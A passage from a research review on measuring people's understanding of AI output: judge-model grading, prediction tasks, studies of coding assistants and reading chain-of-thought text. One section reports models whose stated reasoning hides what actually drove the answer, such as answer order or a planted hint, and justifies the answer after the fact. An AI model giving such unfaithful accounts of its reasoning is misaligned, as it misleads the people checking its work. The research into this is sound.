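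Smith and Zilles compared their grading software with human graders on 6,380 answers to 42 questions and got a kappa of 0.58. In most disagreements, the software passed an answer that the humans failed. Smith and colleagues later had GPT-4o match each phrase of an explanation to the lines of code it described, expecting line-by-line descriptions to break into more pieces. This method separated multistructural from relational answers with a kappa of 0.61. Two human researchers agreed with each other at kappas of 0.80 and 0.83 on the two questions they both graded.

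Other studies have found smaller gaps. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024), the most common score from several runs of a model agreed with human graders almost as closely as they agreed with each other. In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a model-based grader marking answers to detective-style reasoning cases gave the same mark as a human 87.4% of the time, while two humans agreed 88.6% of the time.

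The difficulty of the material may explain some of the difference. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared models with human graders on 1,200 exam answers. Every model agreed with the human graders less than the graders agreed with each other, and the gap was largest on the questions that demanded the most thought. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), most models also graded difficult questions more generously than teaching assistants did. This is a problem for teach-backs, because the difficult part of grading them is telling a 2 from a 3. Several of these studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer models may well come closer to human graders.

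Models can also overrate a person's understanding when an explanation is well written. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), experts and a language model graded explanations of steps in logic proofs on a four-point scale. The model's scores for clarity were close to the experts', but the experts gave an average of 1.66 for how well the explanations tied each step to a subgoal of the proof, and the model gave 2.47. Another language model had written the explanations, so they were probably fluent even where they were flawed. A user who writes well might also be scored too highly, while one who is working in a second language or hesitates to commit might lose marks for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

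It is also easier to notice that an explanation is inadequate than to work out what is wrong with it. *Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?* (2025) reports that when researchers checked GPT-4's feedback on students' explanations of code, it correctly identified the students' errors in only 38% to 59% of cases, depending on the setup.

People often try to get past a judge model with tautologies. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 62% of the rejected explanations merely repeated the prompt or the names of variables. The judge evidently caught many of these, but we can't tell from a count of rejections how many got through.

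Users can also have an AI write the explanation for them. To get a rough sign of AI use, Verheyden and colleagues recorded when participants left the test page and quickly came back, but those participants could have been checking a message. An AI-written explanation may score especially well if the AI judging it is from the same model family as the one that wrote it, because models tend to rate text in their own style higher. To avoid this bias, Sankaranarayanan used GPT-4o to judge explanations of code that Claude had written, but a user could bring the bias back by getting the explanation from ChatGPT.

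A judge model can also make the same mistake as the first model. If both give 90% as the answer to the disease question, the judge will pass a user who repeats that figure and fail one who explains why it should be 9%. Using a judge from another model family makes this less likely, but two models trained on similar text may still make the same errors.

### Predicting the model's next output

Researchers can also show people new inputs and ask them to predict what the AI will do. They can then run the AI on those inputs and score people by the share of predictions that were correct, without needing a rubric. This mainly tests process understanding, though subject knowledge can also raise scores. Someone who is good at arithmetic can predict a reliable model's answers to sums without knowing anything about the model.

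Baer and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B, with colored highlights meant to show which part of each chart had determined its class. People practiced on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. For some participants the highlights always marked the correct part of the chart, while for others they only partly overlapped with it.

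Of the 51 people who saw fully accurate highlights, 23 correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used; nine described a different pattern and two described none. A test that relied on explanations alone would have failed about half of these good predictors. Those it failed may have learned something they could not put into words, or used a cue that happened to coincide with the real one. By contrast, 12 of the 14 people in the group who named the pattern also predicted well.

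Self-ratings were a poor measure of understanding here too. Averaged over the groups, none of the five ratings had a correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy. People shown the least accurate highlights predicted 52.5% of decisions correctly, barely better than chance, but 37% of them still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Counting predictions as right or wrong throws away information when there are many possible outputs. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop paper, tried out a finer measure that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed:

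Loss in Value = value of the AI's chosen move − value of the move the person predicted

Both values are the AI's own estimates. In this study, the AI played a larger version of tic-tac-toe, and the value of a move was the AI's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. If the AI picks a move worth 0.40, a person who predicted a move worth 0.38 has a loss of 0.02, and one who predicted a move worth −0.30 has a loss of 0.70. Right-or-wrong scoring would mark both predictions wrong, although the first person has nearly understood which moves the AI rates highly.

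The researchers had 69 people predict 17 moves, each using one of two versions of the AI's explanations. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a difference between the versions on one move, while Loss in Value scoring showed differences on six. The researchers saw most of these differences in their charts and did not test them statistically, but the differences helped them discover when one version misled people. That version listed the AI's five best options from its previous turn, which helped while the game was going the same way. When the game changed direction, people kept choosing from the outdated list.

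Loss in Value suits a game in which the AI assigns a number to every possible move, but a written answer has no such number for each prediction a user might make. The measure also uses the AI's estimates as the standard, so a low loss means that a person's predictions fit those estimates, whether or not the AI plays well.

Asking people to predict which answers the model will get wrong tests whether they understand its reliability, but a simple accuracy score can mislead if the model is usually right. If a model gets 5 questions out of 100 wrong, someone who predicts that it will never fail scores 95% without foreseeing any of the errors. A fair score counts separately the errors people foresaw and the right answers they wrongly doubted. Hoffman and colleagues advise collecting a confidence rating and a written reason with each prediction, which would help to distinguish knowledge from luck.

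### Predicting what happens when the input changes

A test can also reuse the original question with something changed. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports Kim's proposal that a good explanation should enable users to answer questions about the AI, especially about what it would have done under other conditions. Verheyden and colleagues suggest putting short questions like this into software, such as whether the fairness score would go up, go down or stay the same if one group's results became less balanced.

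One question of this kind, used in the worked example, is what happens if the disease is more common. A tester could also ask what happens if the test wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people instead of 9%, which raises the chance that someone who tests positive is ill to about 48%. A user who only says "it goes up" may have guessed, so asking for a rough figure makes it harder to pass by luck. Even a correct figure can mislead the tester if the user has memorized the formula and puts in numbers without knowing why it works.

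Depending on its wording, a question can test understanding of content ("What would the right answer be?") or of process ("What would the model say?"). Changing the patient's name should not change the right answer, but it might change the model's, and a user who expected that would know something about the model that they couldn't learn from probability theory. Testers can use the same approach on reasoning text by removing a sentence and asking readers what depends on it.

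### Repairing or extending the work without help

In the most practical test, people do a task without the AI, such as fixing a fault in a program they made with it or adding a feature. The researcher records whether they succeed and how long they take. Sankaranarayanan removed two safeguards from a working program and gave participants 30 minutes to repair it on their own.

This test mostly measures content understanding and is hard to pass by bluffing. But someone good at debugging may repair a program they never understood while building it. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges this objection and replies that the fault was in code participants had added to their own programs shortly before. That makes the test fairer but does not remove the effect of debugging skill.

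Participants also knew that something was broken, because their task was to find out why courses kept vanishing from the screen. The test therefore covered the repair but not the earlier step of noticing a problem, where users of AI often fail. Hoffman and colleagues list a method that comes closer to testing that step, a "glitch detector" task in which people look for what is wrong in an explanation. The researcher has to plant the errors, and telling people to look for them may make them more suspicious than usual.

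People can also find an algorithm's flaw without understanding the algorithm well. Verheyden and colleagues measured both understanding and the ability to find a flaw in 70 participants, 42 of whom correctly named the group that the algorithm disadvantaged most. Neither test scores nor self-ratings of understanding predicted who would answer correctly; only time spent on the task did. The researchers think this is because the dashboard showed which groups scored worst, so people could read the answer off the screen. Finding a flaw that the screen did not display might have required more understanding.

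### Which test reaches which kind of understanding

| Test | Content understanding | Process understanding | Reliability understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Only the feeling of it | Only the feeling of it | Only the feeling of it |
| Recall and recognition | Shows what people took in, even if it was wrong | Shows which facts about the model they remember | Shows whether they remember error rates they were told |
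| Free explanation scored by rubric | Yes, if the question asks for reasons and the scorer knows the subject | Only if someone knows how the model reached its answer | Partly, if people say when they expect errors and someone checks |
| Predicting the next output | Weakly | Yes, if subject knowledge can't supply the answer | Yes, if people predict which answers will be wrong |
| Predicting the effect of a changed input | Yes, if the question is about the right answer | Yes, if it is about the model's answer | Only if people say which changes will make the model fail |
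| Repairing or extending the work alone | Yes, mixed with general skill | Hardly | No |

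## What people understand of work an AI did for them

An AI model can produce a working program for someone who could not have written it and may not be able to read it. Much of the research on what people understand of such work therefore uses programming, where researchers can ask what a piece of code does and mark the answer right or wrong. These experiments measure content understanding, not how many of the AI's mistakes people caught, although one includes a debugging test that comes close.

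### Learning a new tool with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for running several tasks at once. All of them used Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs, a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and a program that looked up records and handled missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write complete, correct versions of both programs.

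Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code do, and what is wrong with faulty code. The people who had used AI averaged about 50%, and the others about 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, although all 26 completed the second task and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin report the gap in two ways that do not quite agree. The averages differ by 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4%, but they give the gap as 17%, which would be about 4.6 points. They do not explain the discrepancy. The 17% is the difference in percentage points between the group without AI, which scored 67%, and the group with AI, which scored 50%, so the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. Either figure is a large effect for such a short session. The averages were about three quarters of a standard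 deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.74, p = 0.01).

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. The researchers had not preregistered this breakdown, but their explanation for it is plausible. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, and the typical AI user ran into one. Some of those errors teach people how Trio works. For example, Python warns when a program calls one of Trio's functions without waiting for it to run, and fixing that requires learning when to wait. The AI group missed much of this practice, and people need to be able to debug when an AI's code is wrong. As in Sankaranarayanan's repair test, however, people knew there was a bug to find.

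Experiments like this are hard to run because people told not to use AI often use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work alone used AI. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The recordings also showed how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns:

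| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
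| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Had the AI fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The top three groups did about as well as people without AI, or better. The delegators and the two people at the top of the table all let the AI write their code. The main difference was that the two at the top asked about it afterwards, but this comparison involves only six people, so it is weak evidence. The participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

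The group that took longest scored worst, so effort alone does not explain the scores. People who typed out the AI's code by hand did not do noticeably better than those who pasted it. Retyping adds nothing to the answer, like the paraphrases that Chi and colleagues did not count as explanations.

### Understanding one's own program

Learning a skill is different from understanding what one has just made. An experienced programmer who has an AI write a routine function may learn nothing and still understand every line, while a student may learn a lot about web design from a project without knowing what one of its AI-written functions does. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered Trio in general, so it measured learning. Correcting a program requires understanding that particular program, whereas a skill also helps with the next one.

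Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured whether people understood their own programs. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board, where players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. One group used a coding agent that edited their files directly and summarized its changes. The other used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets. The experiment compares two kinds of AI help and has no group that worked without AI.

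The students did not know that a test would follow. After they submitted their game, another model wrote 12 questions for each student from their own files. They could not see their code while they answered, except for the snippets in the questions.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
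| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen to the website if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

These figures average about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users, a large difference by the usual standard (d above 0.80). The gap remained when the researchers controlled for how complete each game was, and they found no sign that the questions differed in difficulty. These checks address the possibility that agent users had finished more of the game and so faced harder questions.

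The overall figure probably exaggerates how much understanding the agent users lost. The biggest gap by far was in recognizing their own code, where they scored 59% and guessing would score 50%. People can recognize a line they typed an hour ago without understanding it, so this is partly a test of memory. The questions about what a piece of code is for are better evidence, and the agent users were still 23 points behind on those. The groups were level on the last type of question, which is closest to changing the numbers in the disease-test example. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how their website behaved but not the code behind it.

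### Why the two groups extended their games equally well

The students in both groups then had 20 minutes to add a reset button, colored symbols and a new way to win by taking all four corners, with only the limited chatbot to help them. The groups met about the same share of the requirements, although the agent users should have done worse if understanding matters for further work.

Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancelled out. The agent had given its users better games to build on, but they understood those games less well. A path model, which divides a difference between groups into the routes that might have produced it, gives these estimates for the effect of having used the agent:

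0.177 (better starting code) − 0.204 (lower comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038

On this account, agent users gained about 18 percentage points, as a share of the requirements, from their better starting code and lost about 20 through weaker comprehension. Neither the remaining effect nor the total effect differed significantly from zero.

The statistical model cannot prove that comprehension caused people to extend their games well, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not comprehension. They controlled for how much web programming each student already knew, but a student who tried harder might have done better on both the questions and the extension. The equal scores do show that people who understand their code poorly are not always stuck without the agent, since a good starting point made up for poor understanding over three small features.

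The quality of the finished games was also a poor guide to what their makers knew. Among chatbot users, the students who had known more beforehand built better games. Among agent users, nearly everyone built a good game, but the students who had known more beforehand still understood theirs better. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, 2025) found a similar gap between work and comprehension when students used GitHub Copilot to add to existing software. Copilot significantly improved their work but not their comprehension (p = 0.59), and the students whose work improved most were not significantly more likely to improve in comprehension.

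Agent users were at least partly aware of the problem. Across both groups, students' ratings of how well they understood their code accounted for about a third of the variation in their comprehension scores, much more than self-ratings did in most studies of explainable AI. Some of that may only reflect which tool they used, since students who watched an agent write their program knew they hadn't written it themselves. They still preferred the agent, and one student who used it wrote, "I didn't have to think at all."

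### When people can look at the code again

In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), 69 students, researchers and professional developers each spent up to 75 minutes on one programming task with any AI tools they liked and up to 75 minutes on another without AI. After each task, a model wrote questions about the participant's own code, and the researchers removed those that were trivial or made no sense. Participants had 20 minutes to write their answers. They could look at the code while answering, as programmers usually can outside an experiment.

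AI helped participants finish much more of the work, with a median completeness score of 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. The median participant answered 87.5% of the questions correctly after using AI and 100% after working without it. With about eight questions per task, that is a difference of one wrong answer. A statistical model that adjusted for task and experience estimated the average loss at about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 11. The true gap may be somewhat bigger, because so many people got full marks without AI that the test could not measure differences in understanding among them.

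Even so, the loss is much smaller than the 17 points in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. The two studies differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that participants in this one had the file open while answering. They switched between windows an average of 87 times when answering questions about work done with AI, and 34 times for work done without it. They had more code to look through in the AI-assisted work, but they also switched more per line of code. If this explanation is right, much of what people lose by letting an AI write their code is familiarity with it, which they can regain by reading the code if they have time and a reason to.

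On one task, reading the AI's work was not enough to understand it. Master's students who wrote a set of tests for a movie-management program averaged 55% on the questions if they had used AI and 93% if they had not. AI also helped most on this task. Only 12 students did it, some with AI and some without, so the exact figures mean little. For the professionals and researchers alone, the estimated effect of AI was about the same as for all participants, but with only 22 people it was far from statistically significant.

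Rereading also depends on being able to read code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that students in a first programming course struggled more with AI-written code than with plain-language descriptions of what it should do. They lacked skill, did not know the style, and tended to assume that the code was correct. That assumption is the most worrying of the three if reading is meant to expose mistakes, because a reader who believes a program is correct will look for reasons why its bugs make sense.

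In Qiao's study, the students who understood the software better also looked back 4.7 times more often than the others at code they had just written. Checking may have improved their understanding, or they may have understood enough to know what needed checking.

### Does it help to ask the AI for explanations?

Balepur and colleagues also compared agent users by how they wrote their prompts and how they reviewed the agent's edits:

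| What agent users did | People | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | | |
| Asked for an explanation of the code | 6 | 63.5% |
| Copied the task's requirements into the prompt | 25 | 65.4% |
| Reported bugs for the agent to fix | 5 | 69.2% |
| Rephrased the requirements in terms of the code | 9 | 74.3% |
| **Reviewing** | | |
| Sent the next prompt without reviewing, which accepted the edits | 6 | 61.5% |
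| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% |
| Accepted all edits at once | 20 | 66.4% |
| Accepted edits file by file | 7 | 77.7% |

Most of this fits the idea that people who use an AI actively tend to understand its work better. A student has to know which part of the program a requirement concerns to rephrase it in terms of the code. Students who reviewed the edits file by file understood more than those who accepted them without looking, but they had also known more web programming beforehand (71% against 60% on the background quiz). Even these students understood less, on average, than those who had written their own code.

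The first row does not match Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which people who asked for explanations were among the best performers. Here they have the lowest average of any prompting style, and they also ranked last in a regression that controlled for background knowledge.

Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers counted. Shen and Tamkin assigned each person a single pattern based on their overall behavior, while Balepur and colleagues counted a student under every style they had used even once. In the latter study, requests for explanations made up less than 5% of 152 prompts, or about seven prompts from six students. Since 25 of the 27 agent users copied requirements into their prompts, at least four of those six must have too. The row mostly describes people who delegated the work and asked for an explanation once along the way. Shen and Tamkin's data would hardly show an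 advantage for explanations either if counted this way, because 21 of the 25 AI users with recordings asked for one at some point, including many who later scored badly.

The students may also have asked for something less useful. Balepur and colleagues' example of such a prompt is "First, explain the whole project", a request for an overview before much of the project exists. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the two best scorers asked about specific code they already had, and the quiz was about the concepts behind Trio, which an assistant can explain well. But a general overview would not help a student recognize which of two snippets was in their own file.

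People may also ask for explanations because they are lost. The six students did slightly better than average on the background quiz, so they were not weak programmers, but this particular project could still have confused them. With so few people, neither study is good evidence about whether explanations help. To find out, researchers have to assign some people to explain and others not to, as in trials of the explanation gates VibeCheck and Deep3.

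### Learning from summaries

People who look something up with a chatbot also get a finished summary. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, argue that this leaves them with shallower knowledge than a web search would, even if both turn up the same facts. Someone using a search engine has to find sources, choose between them and combine the information in them, and a summary removes that work. Seven experiments with 10,462 people supported the theory.

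In some of these experiments, people researched a topic and then wrote advice about it for a friend. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people judged the advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

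Thin advice is only indirect evidence that the writers knew little. They might have known more than they wrote down, particularly since, as PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out, their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice. However, later experiments got the same result with topics that mattered to the participants personally. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) reports a similar result from an earlier and much smaller experiment, which randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT made the work less demanding, but the students who used it argued less well for their recommendations.

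None of these studies gave people a wrong summary to see whether they would notice. A web search might make errors easier to notice, whatever its effect on depth, because someone who reads several pages may find disagreements between them that a single summary can hide.

The wider evidence on learning with AI is more favorable. *The calculator analogy* discusses four meta-analyses from 2025, which all associate using language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. Gains in higher-order reasoning were smaller. These averages cover many ways of teaching with AI, so they are compatible with harm in experiments where people could simply take the answer. They also depend on whether students still had the AI during the test. If they did, the gains are partly what Salomon and colleagues call effects with a technology, and are weaker evidence of what students could do alone.

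### After the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with 1,222 people. Participants first worked through a series of problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

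| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that made the effect look bigger. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions. But people with AI could reach three by asking it for the answers, so more weak students stayed in that group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

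When Liu and colleagues asked the AI users in the second experiment how they had used it, 61% said mainly for direct answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group that never had AI. People who had the AI available but reported not using it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI. The AI cannot have caused that difference, since both groups had worked unaided. People who choose not to use an available AI are probably more able or more determined than average, even though the groups had looked similar on the easy problems at the start. Some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints must also come from differences between the people, so the gap alone doesn't show how much asking for hints helps.

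These experiments measured performance and persistence, not whether people understood what the AI had told them. They matter for correction because checking an answer also takes persistence. A user who suspects an error in a sum has to be willing to work it out themselves, and people who have just had answers on demand seem somewhat less willing to do so. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, which makes working alone feel harder. They tested people only minutes after removing the AI, so the effect could be a brief reluctance to work without it. Nobody yet knows whether it builds up over months of daily use.

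## Whether readers can follow a model's stated reasoning

A programmer who rereads AI-written code can work out what it does, but the code doesn't show how the model came to write it. Some models write reasoning text before their final answer, and this text looks like a record of that process. A reader could teach the text back sentence by sentence, but they would gain process understanding only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer and they can tell which parts mattered.

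### When the text and the process differ

Researchers can check whether reasoning text is accurate by planting something in the prompt that is likely to sway the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options to favor one answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that answer, but their explanations never mentioned the order. In another example, a prompt contained a hint that the answer to a problem was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, and an analysis of its internal workings showed that it got that value by working backwards from the hint. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, finds that reasoning text frequently justifies an answer after the fact.

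Models also fix mistakes without mentioning it. A model may wrongly calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length of 13 when it adds up the sides.

Still, the text often affects the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments on multiplication and similar problems in which researchers replaced numbers in the written steps. The later steps and the final answer changed accordingly, except in easy parts of a problem, where the models had learned shortcuts. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning text is an important part of the process and can sometimes be read as a logical argument, but is not a faithful explanation of the computation. Similarly, a person doing a long sum depends on their jottings, but the jottings may not show how they did it.

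Many users see only a summary of a model's stated reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users summaries, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. A user who explains a summary in their own words is a step further from the model's process than one who explains the raw text.

### The sentence-removal test

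Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. To find the right answers, they used texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written while solving 15 school arithmetic problems. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence. In symbols, sentence *t* depends on an earlier sentence *c* if

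M(question, sentences 1 to *t* − 1 without *c*) ≠ M(question, sentences 1 to *t* − 1)

where M is the next sentence the model writes and ≠ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers removed all randomness from the model's output, so only the deletion could cause a change. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers used only clear cases.

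In one of their problems, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer wants 16. The model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Readers had to choose which of four earlier sentences this doubt depended on:

| Earlier sentence | What the model writes next if the sentence is missing |
|---|---|
| "Okay, let's see." | "Therefore, the total cost should be..." |
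| States the two prices | Much the same as before |
| Notes that every other glass is cheaper | Much the same as before |
| Calculates that 60% of $5 is $3 | Much the same as before |

The right answer is "Okay, let's see," but most readers chose the calculation. Without those opening words, the model went straight to its conclusion and did not check the total.

The 80 participants were native English speakers with university degrees, and all answered the same 50 questions. Each question also showed how the target sentence would begin if the crucial sentence were missing. The best scorers earned a bonus.

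On average, participants got 29% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did those who used AI more often. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, but taking longer did not help.

Agreement among participants was a poor sign that they had understood the model. At least half of them chose the same answer on 25 of the 50 questions, and that answer was right on 10 of the 25 (40%), when guessing would have got about six right. The paper's abstract gives 42% instead of the 40% in its results section, but 40% must be correct because no whole number out of 25 makes 42%.

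Scores differed more between the two models than between any groups of readers. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing. They may have used a rule that is sensible for reading human arguments but misled them about Qwen-3. But there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few odd ones could account for much of the difference.

### What readers mean by "because"

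These scores do not measure whether participants understood the arithmetic. Most probably did, since Levy and colleagues chose problems that educated adults can solve easily. Participants' content understanding may therefore have been intact even though their process understanding was close to nil. The study also does not directly test whether people can correct a model, because the models had solved every problem correctly.

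Deleting sentences also probably doesn't capture what a reader means by "because". Someone who says that the model doubted its total because of the 60% discount is giving a reason for doubt. "Okay, let's see" is not a reason for doubt, even if the model would not have expressed the doubt without it. The test was fair in that its instructions told participants to pick the sentence whose absence would change the target. But it measured how well they could predict the model's behavior, so a teach-back that correctly gives the reasons for each step could fail it completely.

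Another problem is repetition. In a question about sheep in three cities, the target sentence gave Charleston's number as 4 times 20. Most readers chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which is the reason for multiplying by four. The test counted this as wrong because the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention made no difference. Readers could not choose the repetition because the test excludes the sentence immediately before the target, which the model would write again if the researchers deleted it. When a text states a reason twice, deleting either statement alone may change nothing, and the test then counts neither as important.

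Deleting the sentence "Seattle has 20 sheep" changed what the model addressed next, even though the model lost no information, since the problem and an earlier sentence also gave that number. Repetition therefore does not explain why that sentence was the right answer.

People can agree on how an argument fits together even if they can't predict the model. For *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators map the links between steps in 31 reasoning texts, such as which step follows from which. Working separately, the annotators agreed almost completely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also co-wrote the paper, so ordinary readers would probably agree less. The researchers then compared links of this kind with a measure of causal influence, which is how much hiding one step from the model changes its predictions for a later step.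 The measure was not significantly better at identifying the links than assuming that each step depends on those nearest to it. The steps a text presents as reasons therefore seem to be largely different from the steps that influence the model's next words.

A user usually cares less about the next sentence than about which step led to the final answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counting how often it reached the same final answer:

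importance of a step = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

Two steps in one solution to a geometry problem looked nearly identical, since both raised the possibility of an error. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and increased the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, so its importance was 0.42.

Du and colleagues then had other AI models pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models beat a simple baseline but were far from perfect. A model trained for the task did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong but poorly when the answer was right. This is mildly encouraging for correction, because wrong answers are the ones users need to trace, but nobody has run the same test on people.

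Levy and colleagues' results might also differ on harder problems. Du and colleagues found that nearly every solution to competition mathematics problems contained at least one important step, but fewer solutions did when the problems were easy, including problems from the school arithmetic collection that Levy and colleagues used. Readers may find it easier to follow the process when the model needs to write out its steps, although the texts are then much longer.

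### Looking for errors in a long text

Levy and colleagues showed readers no more than about 20 sentences at a time, but reasoning texts often run to more than 100. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users about how they check such texts, and gave them one with errors in it. Some began with the model's plan and asked whether it was reasonable. Others looked at the main assumptions and results, and one looked for places where the model repeated itself. To verify a step, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew. These checks are a form of content understanding, which requires no knowledge of how the model works.

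The length and repetition of the models' reasoning overloaded the nine users, as did the way the models double back, correct themselves and start again. Four of the nine said they could not trace conclusions to their premises. All nine used these models heavily, so less experienced users would probably struggle more.

The researchers also built a tool that marks suspected errors and draws the links between steps. In a test on 13 texts, it found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. Sixteen people who tried it gave it 6.25 out of 7 for helping them find errors. The study had no comparison group, so these ratings don't show that people found more errors with the tool than they would have by reading alone.

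Other experiments have measured how well people find errors that researchers planted. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people identified the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time in plain reasoning text and 85.2% of the time in an interactive graph. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. The participants preferred texts organized into plans or subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. Clicking through the steps may help more than headings do. People who can find two thirds of the faulty steps in plain text are following the argument fairly well.

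A model's reasoning can contain errors that don't make its answer wrong. Lee and colleagues used AI models to map and check another 1,260 texts. In those from reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6% contributed to an answer that was still correct, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Users who reject an answer because they found a mistake in the reasoning will often reject a correct one, so they need to check whether the answer depends on that mistake.

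A model's comments on its own steps are a modest guide to which ones to check. Steps that the model later endorsed were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when it expressed uncertainty and 45.6% when it criticized them. But a model may ignore these comments later in the text. One person who tried Chen and colleagues' tool noticed that a model gave a baseball statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established, although it had found no new evidence.

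### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Readers can also understand everything an explanation states and still draw conclusions it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this with 200 people and simple models that predicted a patient's risk of disease. The explanations were accurate, so any mistake came from how people read them. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each, one that could be checked against the explanation and one that went beyond it. The right response to the second was "cannot infer from the explanation".

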